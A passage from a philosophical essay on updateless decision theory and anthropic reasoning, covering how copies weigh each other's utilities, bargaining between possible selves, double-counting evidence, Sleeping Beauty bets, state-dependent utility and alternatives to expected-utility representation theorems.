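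Linked decisions don't help here, because the other copy has nothing to decide. If both copies face the same choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, each policy has the same value for both, so they meet the coincidence condition and will both give without changing their values.

The updateless formula for choosing a policy contains a single utility function u. In Dai's example, keeping is best if u is the chooser's utility, and giving is best if u is the other copy's utility or the average of the two. An updateless agent who fixes u before she is copied will use the average and give. But she is no longer selfish in the ordinary sense, since each copy cares about the other as much as about herself.

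### A decision that serves two people

The chooser at least knows which utility function is hers. In the incubator, people may have to make a linked decision without knowing this. Suppose the machine fills cell B with probability 0.8 and cell C with probability 0.2 when the coin lands heads, and a ticket costs 70 cents. As before, each person cares only about the money in her own cell. Buying is then worth

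- ½ × 0.30 − ½ × 0.8 × 0.70 = −0.13 to the person in B
- ½ × 0.30 − ½ × 0.2 × 0.70 = +0.08 to the person in C.

The person in B should want everyone to refuse, and the person in C should want everyone to buy. Neither knows which cell she is in, so they can't adopt different policies. Their shared procedure has to weigh one person's loss against the other's gain.

Let U and V be the two utility functions. A policy is efficient if no other policy would give one person more expected utility without giving the other less. If the agents can also randomise, every efficient policy maximises

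aU + bV

for some weights a and b that are not negative and not both zero. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with the expected value of U on one axis and of V on the other. Randomising between two policies gives the points on the straight line between them, so the region of possible results has no dents. An efficient policy lies on the upper right edge of this region, where we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the ratio of a to b.

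For the 70-cent ticket, buying maximises the weighted sum if b is more than 1.625 times a, and refusing maximises it if b is less. Both choices are efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't determine whether to buy.

"Equal weights" has no definite meaning until we have a common unit for the two utility functions. Equal weights give −0.13 + 0.08 = −0.05, so both people refuse. But if we measure the utility of the person in C in half-dollars, which doesn't change what she wants, buying is worth 0.16 to her, the sum becomes +0.03, and both people buy.

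Exact copies have a natural common unit, because the same program assigns the same number to the same amount of money in its own cell, but we still need weights. Replying to Skalse, the commenter cousin_it argued that a very smart agent would modify itself on starting up, before it observed anything, to adopt a weighted sum of its copies' selfish utilities. Each weight would be the agent's prior probability of being that copy. In Dai's example, the weights would be ½ and ½, and the chooser would give.

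This probability is less clear in the incubator. Because the machine favors cell B, SIA gives a 60% chance of being the person in B, and SSA gives 65%. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the highest price is about 64 cents, while equal weights give about 67 cents. It is also doubtful whether these chances should be the weights at all, since each person's expected utility already reflects how often she exists, and weighting it by her chance of existing counts that twice.

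The weighted sum also gives more influence to people who care about more worlds. Take the original incubator, in which each person is equally likely to be created after heads. If both people are physically selfish and have equal weights, they pay up to 2/3. Now suppose Beauty is psychologically selfish, so that she also counts Snow White's loss in the world where Snow White is alone. The sum for buying becomes

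[½(1 − x) − ¼x] + [½(1 − x) − ½x] = 1 − 1.75x,

and the highest price falls to 4/7, or about 57 cents. Beauty has changed the shared decision just by caring about a world that she isn't in. Snow White might call this unfair, but the theory has no rule against it.

### Can the copies make a deal?

Skalse replied to cousin_it that the argument doesn't apply only to copies. Any two agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if enforcing a deal takes fewer resources than fighting. They might adopt a shared utility function through acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without communicating because each can work out what the other would do. By that argument, very intelligent agents would hardly ever have different utility functions. cousin_it answered that copies are a much simpler case, because they reason identically until they observe something.

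Van Merwijk listed practical obstacles. An agent might need an external device to reprogram itself, and so might have to make observations first. It might not know that it has copies. Two human sociopaths couldn't start valuing each other's welfare without large changes to their brains. cousin_it accepted that his claim was about idealised updateless agents. Having to make observations first is a serious obstacle even for a very capable agent, because the chooser in Dai's example no longer wants the change once she knows her role.

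Bargaining after that point is harder than it looks from the formula aU + bV. In the counterfactual mugging, suppose the versions of you that see tails and heads each care only about their own money. Paying costs the tails version $100 and brings the heads version $10,000, so it increases the weighted sum whenever b is more than a hundredth of a. But a self-interested bargainer accepts a deal only if it leaves her better off than no deal, and the tails version would lose $100. The heads version would gladly share her winnings, but she can't send money from one possible world to another.

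The heads and tails versions could reach a deal if Omega also played the game in reverse on the same toss, asking the heads version for $100 and rewarding the tails version if the heads version would pay. If both pay, each gains $9,900. The deal needs no enforcement as long as the two versions reason alike, because neither can expect the other to pay while she refuses.

Beauty and Snow White have fewer opportunities to exchange favours. If both are physically selfish, neither can do anything for the other in a world where she is alone, because the other isn't there to benefit. They can exchange favours only in the tails world, where they both exist, unless a predictor lets one person's choice decide whether the other is created.

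People with wider concerns could trade more. If Snow White wanted a certain charity to have money in every world, Beauty could support it in the world where Snow White is missing, and Snow White could support Beauty's favourite charity in return. Each would have to know enough about the other's values to decide what to do. Someone who doesn't exist in the actual world can keep her side of a deal there only through a predictor or another agent whose decision is linked to hers.

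### Counting copies twice

An agent who adds up her copies' winnings has to be careful about what she updates on. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (EDT is evidential decision theory) quotes an example from Paul Christiano. You think a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time tells you it is true. You have to decide how confidently to bet on the statement.

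The sensible answer is 99%, so you should risk up to $99 to win $1. But suppose the universe contains N copies of you with separate calculators. You care about their total winnings, and you know that everyone whose calculator gives the answer "true" will choose as you do. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see that answer, and if it is false, only 0.01N do. For a bet that wins $1 or loses $1,000, an agent who updates and then adds up the copies' results gets

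0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ 0.88N,

so she accepts. With the prior probabilities, the same bet is worth

½ × 0.99N − ½ × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ −4.5N.

She has used the calculator's reliability twice, once to update her probability and once to work out how many copies are betting. If the agent cares about every world, the price of 4/5 in the incubator and the $910 in Psy-Kosh's problem come from the same mistake. The next table gives the largest loss that each kind of agent would risk to win $1.

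| | Adds up the copies' results | Counts only her own result |
|---|---|---|
| **Updates on the calculator** | $9,801 | $99 |
| **Keeps the prior** | $99 | $1 |

An agent who cares about all her copies gets the sensible odds by keeping the prior, while one who cares only about her own winnings gets them by updating. In the remaining combination, an agent who keeps the prior and counts only her own bet ignores the calculator. An updateless selfish agent avoids this by asking in advance how often her own calculator would say "true" in each case, which again gives $99.

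A similar combination can lead Sleeping Beauty to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* takes this example from Rachael Briggs. We can set its adjustable amount at $1. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 if the coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she follows SIA and counts both wakings after tails, that bet is worth

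⅓ × (−19) + ⅔ × 2 × 6 ≈ $1.67.

So she takes every bet and ends up $2 poorer whether the coin lands heads or tails. After heads she has won $17 and lost $19, and after tails she has lost $14 and won $12.

### The case for updating anyway

The post's author doesn't think this shows that Beauty should stop updating. If she can make a binding plan on Sunday, EDT already implies that she should plan to take only the first bet. If she can't, the first bet is in the past when she wakes up, and the second looks favourable given what she now believes. Taking both bets is a bad plan, but she never had a choice between plans. The author sees no reason to give weight to a world in which the coin landed differently, since that world doesn't exist.

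The author also argues that what you believe shouldn't depend on your decision theory or on how altruistic you are. The calculator example causes trouble only for an agent who follows something like EDT and cares about its copies. It would be odd if such an agent should have different beliefs about the world from an egoist with the same evidence. This is a good argument about belief, but an updateless agent can accept it, because she can believe that tails is more likely and still use her prior to choose a policy.

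The author also argues that refusing to update can lead to bad bets. Ten people enter a room, and God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one random person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that pays 1 + C dollars on heads and costs $1 on tails. Suppose you have a red jacket, don't update on it, and care only about your own money. With C = 4, you value the bet at ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = $2 and accept. But before the toss, the policy of accepting was worth

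½ × 0.1 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −$0.25

to you, because you had only a one in ten chance of getting a jacket after heads. This counts against an agent who doesn't update but still judges one act at a time. It doesn't count against UDT, which evaluates the policy and gets −$0.25.

Dai suggested in a comment that updating may suit agents with indexical values. The calculator table partly supports this, since the agent who counts only her own result gets sensible odds by updating. Beauty also avoids the losing pair of bets if, at each waking, she cares only about her winnings from that waking. She then values the second bet at ⅓ × (−19) + ⅔ × 6 ≈ −$2.33 and refuses it. But updating doesn't remove the conflict in the copying case, where the egoist still wants to change herself beforehand.

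The post's author accepts that an agent may have good reason to stop updating from now on and use her current prior. Dai asked why she should pick that prior. Suppose you resolve today to use today's prior if you ever become updateless. When the time comes, you could reason that your 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about the theory, and use his prior instead. The author answered that he isn't bound by a resolution nobody made. Another reader asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to have had the power to fix your values for good.

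The author's answer seems right for an agent with a settled utility function. But Dai's worry was about people, who have no such function and may come to see their present values as a mistake.

### Recovering the best policy by changing beliefs

We could change what an agent believes about where she is, instead of changing how she chooses. Cooper and colleagues consider a causal decision theorist who thinks she might be one of the things that depend on her choice, such as a prediction of her. They ask when she can reach the policy that was best beforehand.

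In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that prevents new memories and faces the decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each waking with probability

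F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can imagine that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking and follows the majority with probability 5/6. This gives exactly the right F(p). With six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. If she is real, defecting gains her 2. If she is a simulation, cooperating may lead Theodora to cooperate. A policy passes the test if, when Dorothea expects to follow it, no single act would do better than the policy.

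| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected utility beforehand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

All three policies in the table pass, including the best possible policy (the last) and the worst (the middle one). Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy always passes if the dependence is differentiable, meaning roughly that the other agents' behaviour changes smoothly with one's own. They don't prove that an agent with these beliefs will choose the best policy over the others that pass.

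They also prove that if the dependence can jump, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs about one's location make the best policy pass. Beliefs are reasonable only if they give some probability to being each exact copy of oneself that might exist, and zero probability to being in a situation that couldn't occur.

All of this uses one utility function. Each twin is selfish, and Dorothea's calculation uses her own payoffs throughout, even when she imagines being a simulation in Theodora's mind. Theodora could do a similar calculation with her own payoffs and might reach a different policy. The theorem therefore helps an agent pursue a given utility function, but the two copies in Dai's example disagree about which one to pursue.

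### When does an agent want to stay as it is?

The egoist's wish to change herself before the copying is an example of a wider problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent will want to keep its present way of deciding. They say a property "tiles" if agents that have it aren't motivated to change it over time.

Their simplest theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the utility of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

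Dai's example satisfies the assumption, since the copies' pleasure depends only on what the chooser does. The egoist still wants to change herself because the theorem also assumes that every stage of the agent has the same prior and utility function, and hers don't. Before the copying, she judges the decision by ½U + ½V, where U is now the chooser's utility and V is the other copy's. The chooser judges it by U alone. Demski and colleagues remark that UDT can be seen as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves. A single utility function already fixes the weights on those selves.

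Even agents that share a utility function can fail to coordinate. UDT's original version chooses an action separately for each observation. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button, forgets what it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press red the other time with probability r, green is worth 10(1 − r) and red is worth 5r. Red is better if r is above 2/3, so the agent can end up with $5 instead of $10 although both of its choices serve the same goal. The theorems for this version of UDT need extra assumptions that rule out such failures.

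Some later work has moved away from updateless agents. Abram Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the MATS research fellowship programme. He models two learning processes that do update, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and asks when one should trust the other.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also studies agents that update. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include their own behaviour, so an agent can treat what it expects to do as evidence about what similar agents will do. They can settle on outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria, meaning that some agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. These beliefs could lead two selfish copies to cooperate when both have a choice. But they wouldn't give the chooser in Dai's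 example a reason to give up her one unit, because the other copy makes no decision that hers could be evidence about.

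## Must preferences over all these worlds take the form of a utility function?

The expected utility formula needs a number for every outcome. Economists and philosophers usually justify these numbers with a representation theorem. It shows that if an agent's preferences between options satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities.

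Some of these axioms are harder to accept when the agent is missing from some worlds. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, but Snow White may be unable to compare a life with never existing. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a mixture of A and some third option to the same mixture with B in place of A. The usual argument for this assumes that she stops caring about worlds she has ruled out, which an updateless agent doesn't do. The best-known theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage, also requires that any prize be available in any state of the world, even one where she doesn't exist to receive it.

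### Prizes for people who aren't there

In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state, and the agent has to rank every possible assignment. Some acts therefore assign "Snow White enjoys a dollar" to the world where only Beauty exists. Hammond (1997), in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains*, says that when there is a risk of death, it makes no sense to assume that the same consequences are possible in every state. The same difficulty arises when the agent might never have existed.

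The economist Robert Aumann describes a related case in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Money would mean less to him if she died, an example of what economists call state-dependent utility. His bets on the operation are therefore a poor guide to how likely he thinks she is to survive.

Savage answered that we should describe the consequences more fully, for example as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) objects that the man must then rank impossible acts, such as one that delivers this consequence after the operation has failed. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* discusses three ways of dealing with such acts and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs.

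An updateless agent can choose a policy without ranking impossible acts, because the outcome function returns only what would happen in each world. Impossible acts matter only if we want to derive her utility function from her preferences the way Savage did.

### Belief or concern?

Suppose the husband, whom Baccelli calls Mr Smith, thinks success and failure are equally likely, but a dollar is worth half as much to him if his wife dies. He is then indifferent between winning $40 if the operation succeeds and $80 if it fails, since ½ × 40 = ½ × ½ × 80. A second man, who values dollars equally in both cases but thinks success has a probability of ⅔, is also indifferent, since ⅔ × 40 = ⅓ × 80. The two men make the same choices about every such bet. Mr Smith satisfies all of Savage's axioms, yet Savage's method implies that he thinks success is twice as likely as failure.

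The same trick works for any set of worlds. Choose a positive number a(w) for each world w, multiply the world's probability by a(w), and divide all its utilities by a(w). Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Every product P(w)u(w) changes by the same factor, so the agent's choices stay the same.

We can try this on a total utilitarian in the incubator when the ticket costs 60 cents. We double the odds of tails, from 1:1 to 2:1, and halve the utilities in the tails world.

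| | Probability of tails | Utility of buying, heads | Utility of buying, tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1/2 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| Altered agent | 2/3 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.067 |

The original agent thinks tails has a probability of ½ and counts both winners, while the altered agent uses the probability that SIA recommends and counts only one. At any ticket price x, the altered agent's expected utility is two thirds of the original agent's, so both pay up to 2/3, and nobody could tell them apart by offering them tickets.

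Some defenders of UDT conclude that SIA and SSA are ways of weighting concern rather than rules for belief. Suppose an event with probability ¼ would create eight extra copies of you. Everyone who exists then chooses between a dollar if the event happened and a dollar if it didn't. If you add up the copies' winnings, the first option is worth ¼ × 9 = $2.25 and the second ¾ × 1 = $0.75. If you average them, the first is worth $0.25 and the second $0.75. So you can keep the probability at ¼ and still make the choice that SIA implies, by adding the winnings, or the one that SSA implies, by averaging them.

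This shows that we can treat SIA as a form of concern, but it may also be a belief, because the choices fit both descriptions. In the incubator, we stipulate that the coin is fair, which gives the probability of ½ a meaning apart from anyone's choices. We have no such chance process to give meaning to a prior over all possible worlds, so if an agent gives little weight to a world, its choices don't reveal whether it finds the world improbable or unimportant.

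We can learn even less from an agent's choices about a world where the agent's utility is constant. If nothing would matter to Mr Smith after his wife's death, he would never bet on the operation failing, just like someone certain that it would succeed. A physically selfish Snow White treats the world with only Beauty in the same way. If we give that world a probability of zero and rescale the other two to 2/3 and 1/3, she still pays up to 2/3. This is why the operator I, which makes utility constant in such worlds, could lead to the same choices as updating.

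### Getting them apart

The economist Jacques Drèze studied agents who can influence the events they bet on. His example is an archer who is offered money for missing a target and may miss on purpose. This makes the archer's bets misleading, but what people do to make an event more or less likely can show how much they want it to happen. Baccelli points out that inferring desires from such efforts doesn't work for Mr Smith, who has no influence over the operation.

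An updateless agent can't change the probability of a world, but she may be able to change whether she exists in it. When Omega creates her only if it expects her to press a button that costs her $1, pressing it shows that she values her life at least about a dollar more than never existing. We can infer this only if we know how accurate Omega is.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, suggest asking about hypothetical probabilities instead. Suppose we ask Mr Smith to imagine that success and failure are equally likely, and he says he would need twice the prize after a failure. Since we supplied the probabilities, the difference must come from his utilities. If he also demands twice the prize in real bets, he must think the two outcomes are equally likely. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) proves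 a general version of this result, using a second set of preferences over lotteries in which each prize comes with a specified state of the world.

Snow White could answer such questions about worlds without her. For example, would she prefer a life worth 6 for certain, or a 50% chance of a life worth 10 with non-existence otherwise? If she is indifferent, her c is 2. But Baccelli notes that these answers express preferences nobody could act on, because nobody ever chooses between having one set of beliefs and having another. He argues that any complete solution has to use preferences of this kind, which seems right for non-existence too.

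Choosing a policy doesn't require separating probability from utility. Let V(w, π) be the probability of world w multiplied by the utility of what happens there under policy π. An updateless agent only needs to add up V over all the worlds. The coincidence condition then applies to these products, so two agents with different priors can follow each other's decisions if their utilities differ in a way that compensates, as with the two agents in the table. An agent that updates on evidence does need separate probabilities, at least for forming beliefs.

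### One choice of policy

Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 50% chance of nothing, so these preferences violate independence.

The standard argument against them is that they can lead you to pay for nothing. Suppose you get one of the first two options only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, you pay a cent to switch from the million to the gamble, because you prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands heads, you pay another cent to switch back to the certain million, so you have spent two cents to end up where you started.

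An updateless agent with the same preferences wouldn't pay the second cent. She still counts the tails world after the coin has landed heads, so she sticks to the policy of taking the gamble. The argument for independence therefore depends on the agent updating. An agent who doesn't update can violate independence and remain consistent over time.

The prior fixes the probabilities of all the worlds, so choosing a policy means choosing one of the available lotteries. An updateless agent makes this choice only once. Consistency is a relation between several decisions, so nothing forces her to rank lotteries by their expected utility.

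For example, she could choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the counterfactual mugging, she still considers the heads world, but she refuses to pay because paying could cost her $100 and refusing can't cost her anything.

Paying in the counterfactual mugging is consistent with independence. It may look like a violation because an updateless agent prefers not to lose $100 but pays when the loss is part of a mixture with the other side of the coin. But independence applies only when both mixtures have the same third option, and here the heads worlds differ because only one has a prize.

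One could answer that an agent's preferences should also cover choices it never faces, so its choices from different shorter lists of policies should be consistent with each other. A defender of the argument can reply that this asks what the agent would do after learning that most policies were forbidden, which brings updating back in. That reply is fair if the agent's options are permanently fixed. An engineer who doesn't yet know which policies will be available needs a ranking that works for many lists, but ranking policies by their worst outcomes would also meet that need.

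Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, works out what an agent ought to prefer from probabilities and utilities, instead of deriving those from the agent's preferences. He starts with a weak dominance principle, roughly that an option is better if it is better in every state. He then adds principles about when an agent should be indifferent and, with some natural assumptions, recovers all the preferences of expected utility theory.

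An example shows how such a derivation can work for a single choice. Two worlds are equally likely, and one policy gives utilities of 10 and 0 in them, while another gives 4 and 4. If we accept that moving some utility from one world to an equally likely one makes no difference, then the first policy is as good as one that gives 5 and 5, which is better than 4 and 4 in both worlds.

This doesn't require a second decision, but someone who prefers the best worst outcome will reject the step from 10 and 0 to 5 and 5. It also requires utilities to mean something before we have any preferences between lotteries, and that meaning is in doubt for worlds without the agent. Easwaran himself says that other principles could lead to different theories, including ones that allow the preferences about the millions.

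Easwaran also explains why we can't justify expected utility by its long-run results. The long-run argument is that over many independent choices, the total value is very likely to be close to the sum of the expected values. Easwaran objects that a good series can contain bad individual choices, and that no finite series makes the result certain. The argument is even weaker for a policy covering every possible world, because an agent chooses such a policy only once.

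I think the best answer depends on what the agent values. If it cares about what happens in each world regardless of what happens in the others, we can say what it prefers within one world without mentioning the rest. Hill (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, calls a condition of this kind State Consistency and treats it as the minimum needed to speak of preferences given a state. With some further conditions, this separability lets us write the value of a policy as a sum over worlds, as with V. But rationality doesn't require separability. Dai's original version of UDT allowed preferences about one program's history to depend on another's.

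Giving up separability affects linked decisions. Suppose we add a world in which the agent loses $1,000 whatever her policy is. An agent who looks only at worst outcomes becomes indifferent between paying Omega and refusing, since her worst outcome is now the same either way. Under expected utility, the extra world would make no difference, and the coincidence condition relies on this.

If updateless agents have no reason to make their decisions fit together in the usual way, perhaps this is instead a reason not to be updateless. Someone who finds expected utility more convincing than the case for paying Omega could reasonably conclude this.

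### Dai on uncertainty about who one is

In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai argued that independence also fails when an agent doesn't know who or where it is in a world. Independence makes sense for possible worlds because only one of them is actual. But two locations in the same world are both real, and what happens at one can affect how much the agent cares about what happens at the other.

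In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If you both press A, or both press B, the chance of success is ½. If you both press C, success is certain. But from your perspective, pressing C gives you an even chance of getting A or B, because you are equally likely to be the original or the copy. Since A and B are equally good, independence implies that C is no better than either, even though C is clearly better.

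The problem disappears if outcomes describe the whole world. "Both get A" and "one gets each" are different outcomes, and we can rank them without asking how likely you are to be the original. Dai points out that the probability of being at a location then has no role in the decision. So his argument is a good one against assigning utilities to what happens at each location and averaging them, but not against a utility function over complete worlds.

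The selfish agent who averages over the people she might be also violates independence for locations, since she can refuse a ticket before she hears her cell label but buy it whichever label she hears. Her preferences before she hears the label still maximise expected utility over worlds. Whether we count the violation against her depends on whether we think independence should apply to locations.

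### A set of utility functions

An agent that can't compare every pair of options can have a set of utility functions instead of one. It prefers one policy to another if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. If the functions rank the two policies differently, it has no preference between them.

A selfish person may be unable to decide how much an exact copy's money should count in a world without her. Her set of utility functions could then include one for every weight k between 0 and 1. The most she would pay under each function is 2/(3 + k) dollars, so she buys at any price below 50 cents and refuses at any price above about 67 cents. Between those prices, her values don't determine whether she should buy.

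She can treat the utility of non-existence, c, in the same way. The earlier cautious and bold policies had expected utilities of 9 + 0.1c and 8 + 0.5c. If c can be anything from 0 to 2, the cautious policy has the higher expected utility on all her utility functions, but if c can be anything from 0 to 5, it does so on only some of them.

Disagreement isn't the same as indifference. If she were indifferent between the two policies, any improvement to the bold one would make her prefer it. Suppose we add half a unit to each of its outcomes in which she exists. The bold policy is now worth 8.25 + 0.5c, which is still below the cautious policy when c is 0 and above it when c is 5.

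An agent with such gaps in her preferences can make a series of choices that leaves her worse off. She might give up the improved bold policy for the cautious one, and then the cautious one for the original bold policy. Incompleteness is less dangerous for an updateless agent who chooses a policy once. She compares all three together and would never choose the original bold policy, because every utility function in her set ranks the improved one higher.

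Each function in the set still gives "I do not exist" a number, c, but the agent doesn't have to settle on one value. If c could be any number, she could never rank two policies that gave her even slightly different chances of existing, just as if non-existence were incomparable with every life. A limited range avoids this, but she needs a reason for the limits. Easwaran's theory also allows gaps in an agent's preferences, and he leaves open which of them further principles could fill. If we later narrow the range of c, the agent keeps all her preferences and gains new ones.

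### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Abram Demski defends a more radical alternative, based on work by Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their approach, an agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and needn't assign a utility to any complete world. There may not even be complete worlds, since one can always add more detail to a proposition.

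The desirabilities have to fit together. For any propositions E and A,

U(E) = [P(E and A)U(E and A) + P(E and not A)U(E and not A)] / P(E).

In words, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

In Demski's example, your utility is 10 if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. If utility is a function of complete histories, no program can calculate it in every case, because no finite number of days without a press shows that you will never press. But you can still assign it an expected value. Suppose you give probability ½ to never pressing, ¼ to pressing on the first day, ⅛ to pressing on the second, and so on. The expected utility starts at 0, then falls to about −3.3 after one day without a press and to −6 after two.

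Critics reply that this only works when the probabilities can be computed. Suppose a button press depends on whether a randomly chosen program ever stops running. No program can then calculate the probability of a press, so none can calculate the desirability either. Critics add that an agent can have an ordinary utility function over worlds described in terms of people and buttons, without knowing any physics. I think this weakens the case for abandoning worlds, but I still find it easier to believe that people have attitudes to propositions than that they assign a utility to every complete world.

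Jeffrey and Bolker's approach doesn't separate belief from concern either. Suppose that a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of zero, and that A and not-A are equally likely and have desirabilities of 1 and −1. As long as every original desirability is above −2, we can replace P(X) by P(X)(1 + ½U(X)) and U(X) by U(X)/(1 + ½U(X)) for every proposition X without changing any preferences. But A then has a probability of ¾ and a desirability of ⅔, while not-A has a probability of ¼ and a desirability of −2.

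The proposition "Snow White does not exist" causes no special difficulty under an updateless prior. In the incubator it has probability ¼. Suppose this is made up of 0.20 for her being absent while Beauty is happy, with desirability 5, and 0.05 for her being absent while Beauty is unhappy, with desirability 0. The desirability of her not existing is then (0.20 × 5 + 0.05 × 0)/0.25 = 4. Snow White doesn't need to describe the rest of either world, but she still has to supply the 5 and the 0, and the approach assumes that she can compare any two propositions with positive probability.

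The proposition "I do not exist" is harder to value. If "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought, the proposition can never be true, so its probability is zero even before any observation and it has no desirability. To value it, Snow White has to replace "I" with something that picks her out even in worlds where she does not exist, such as her name.
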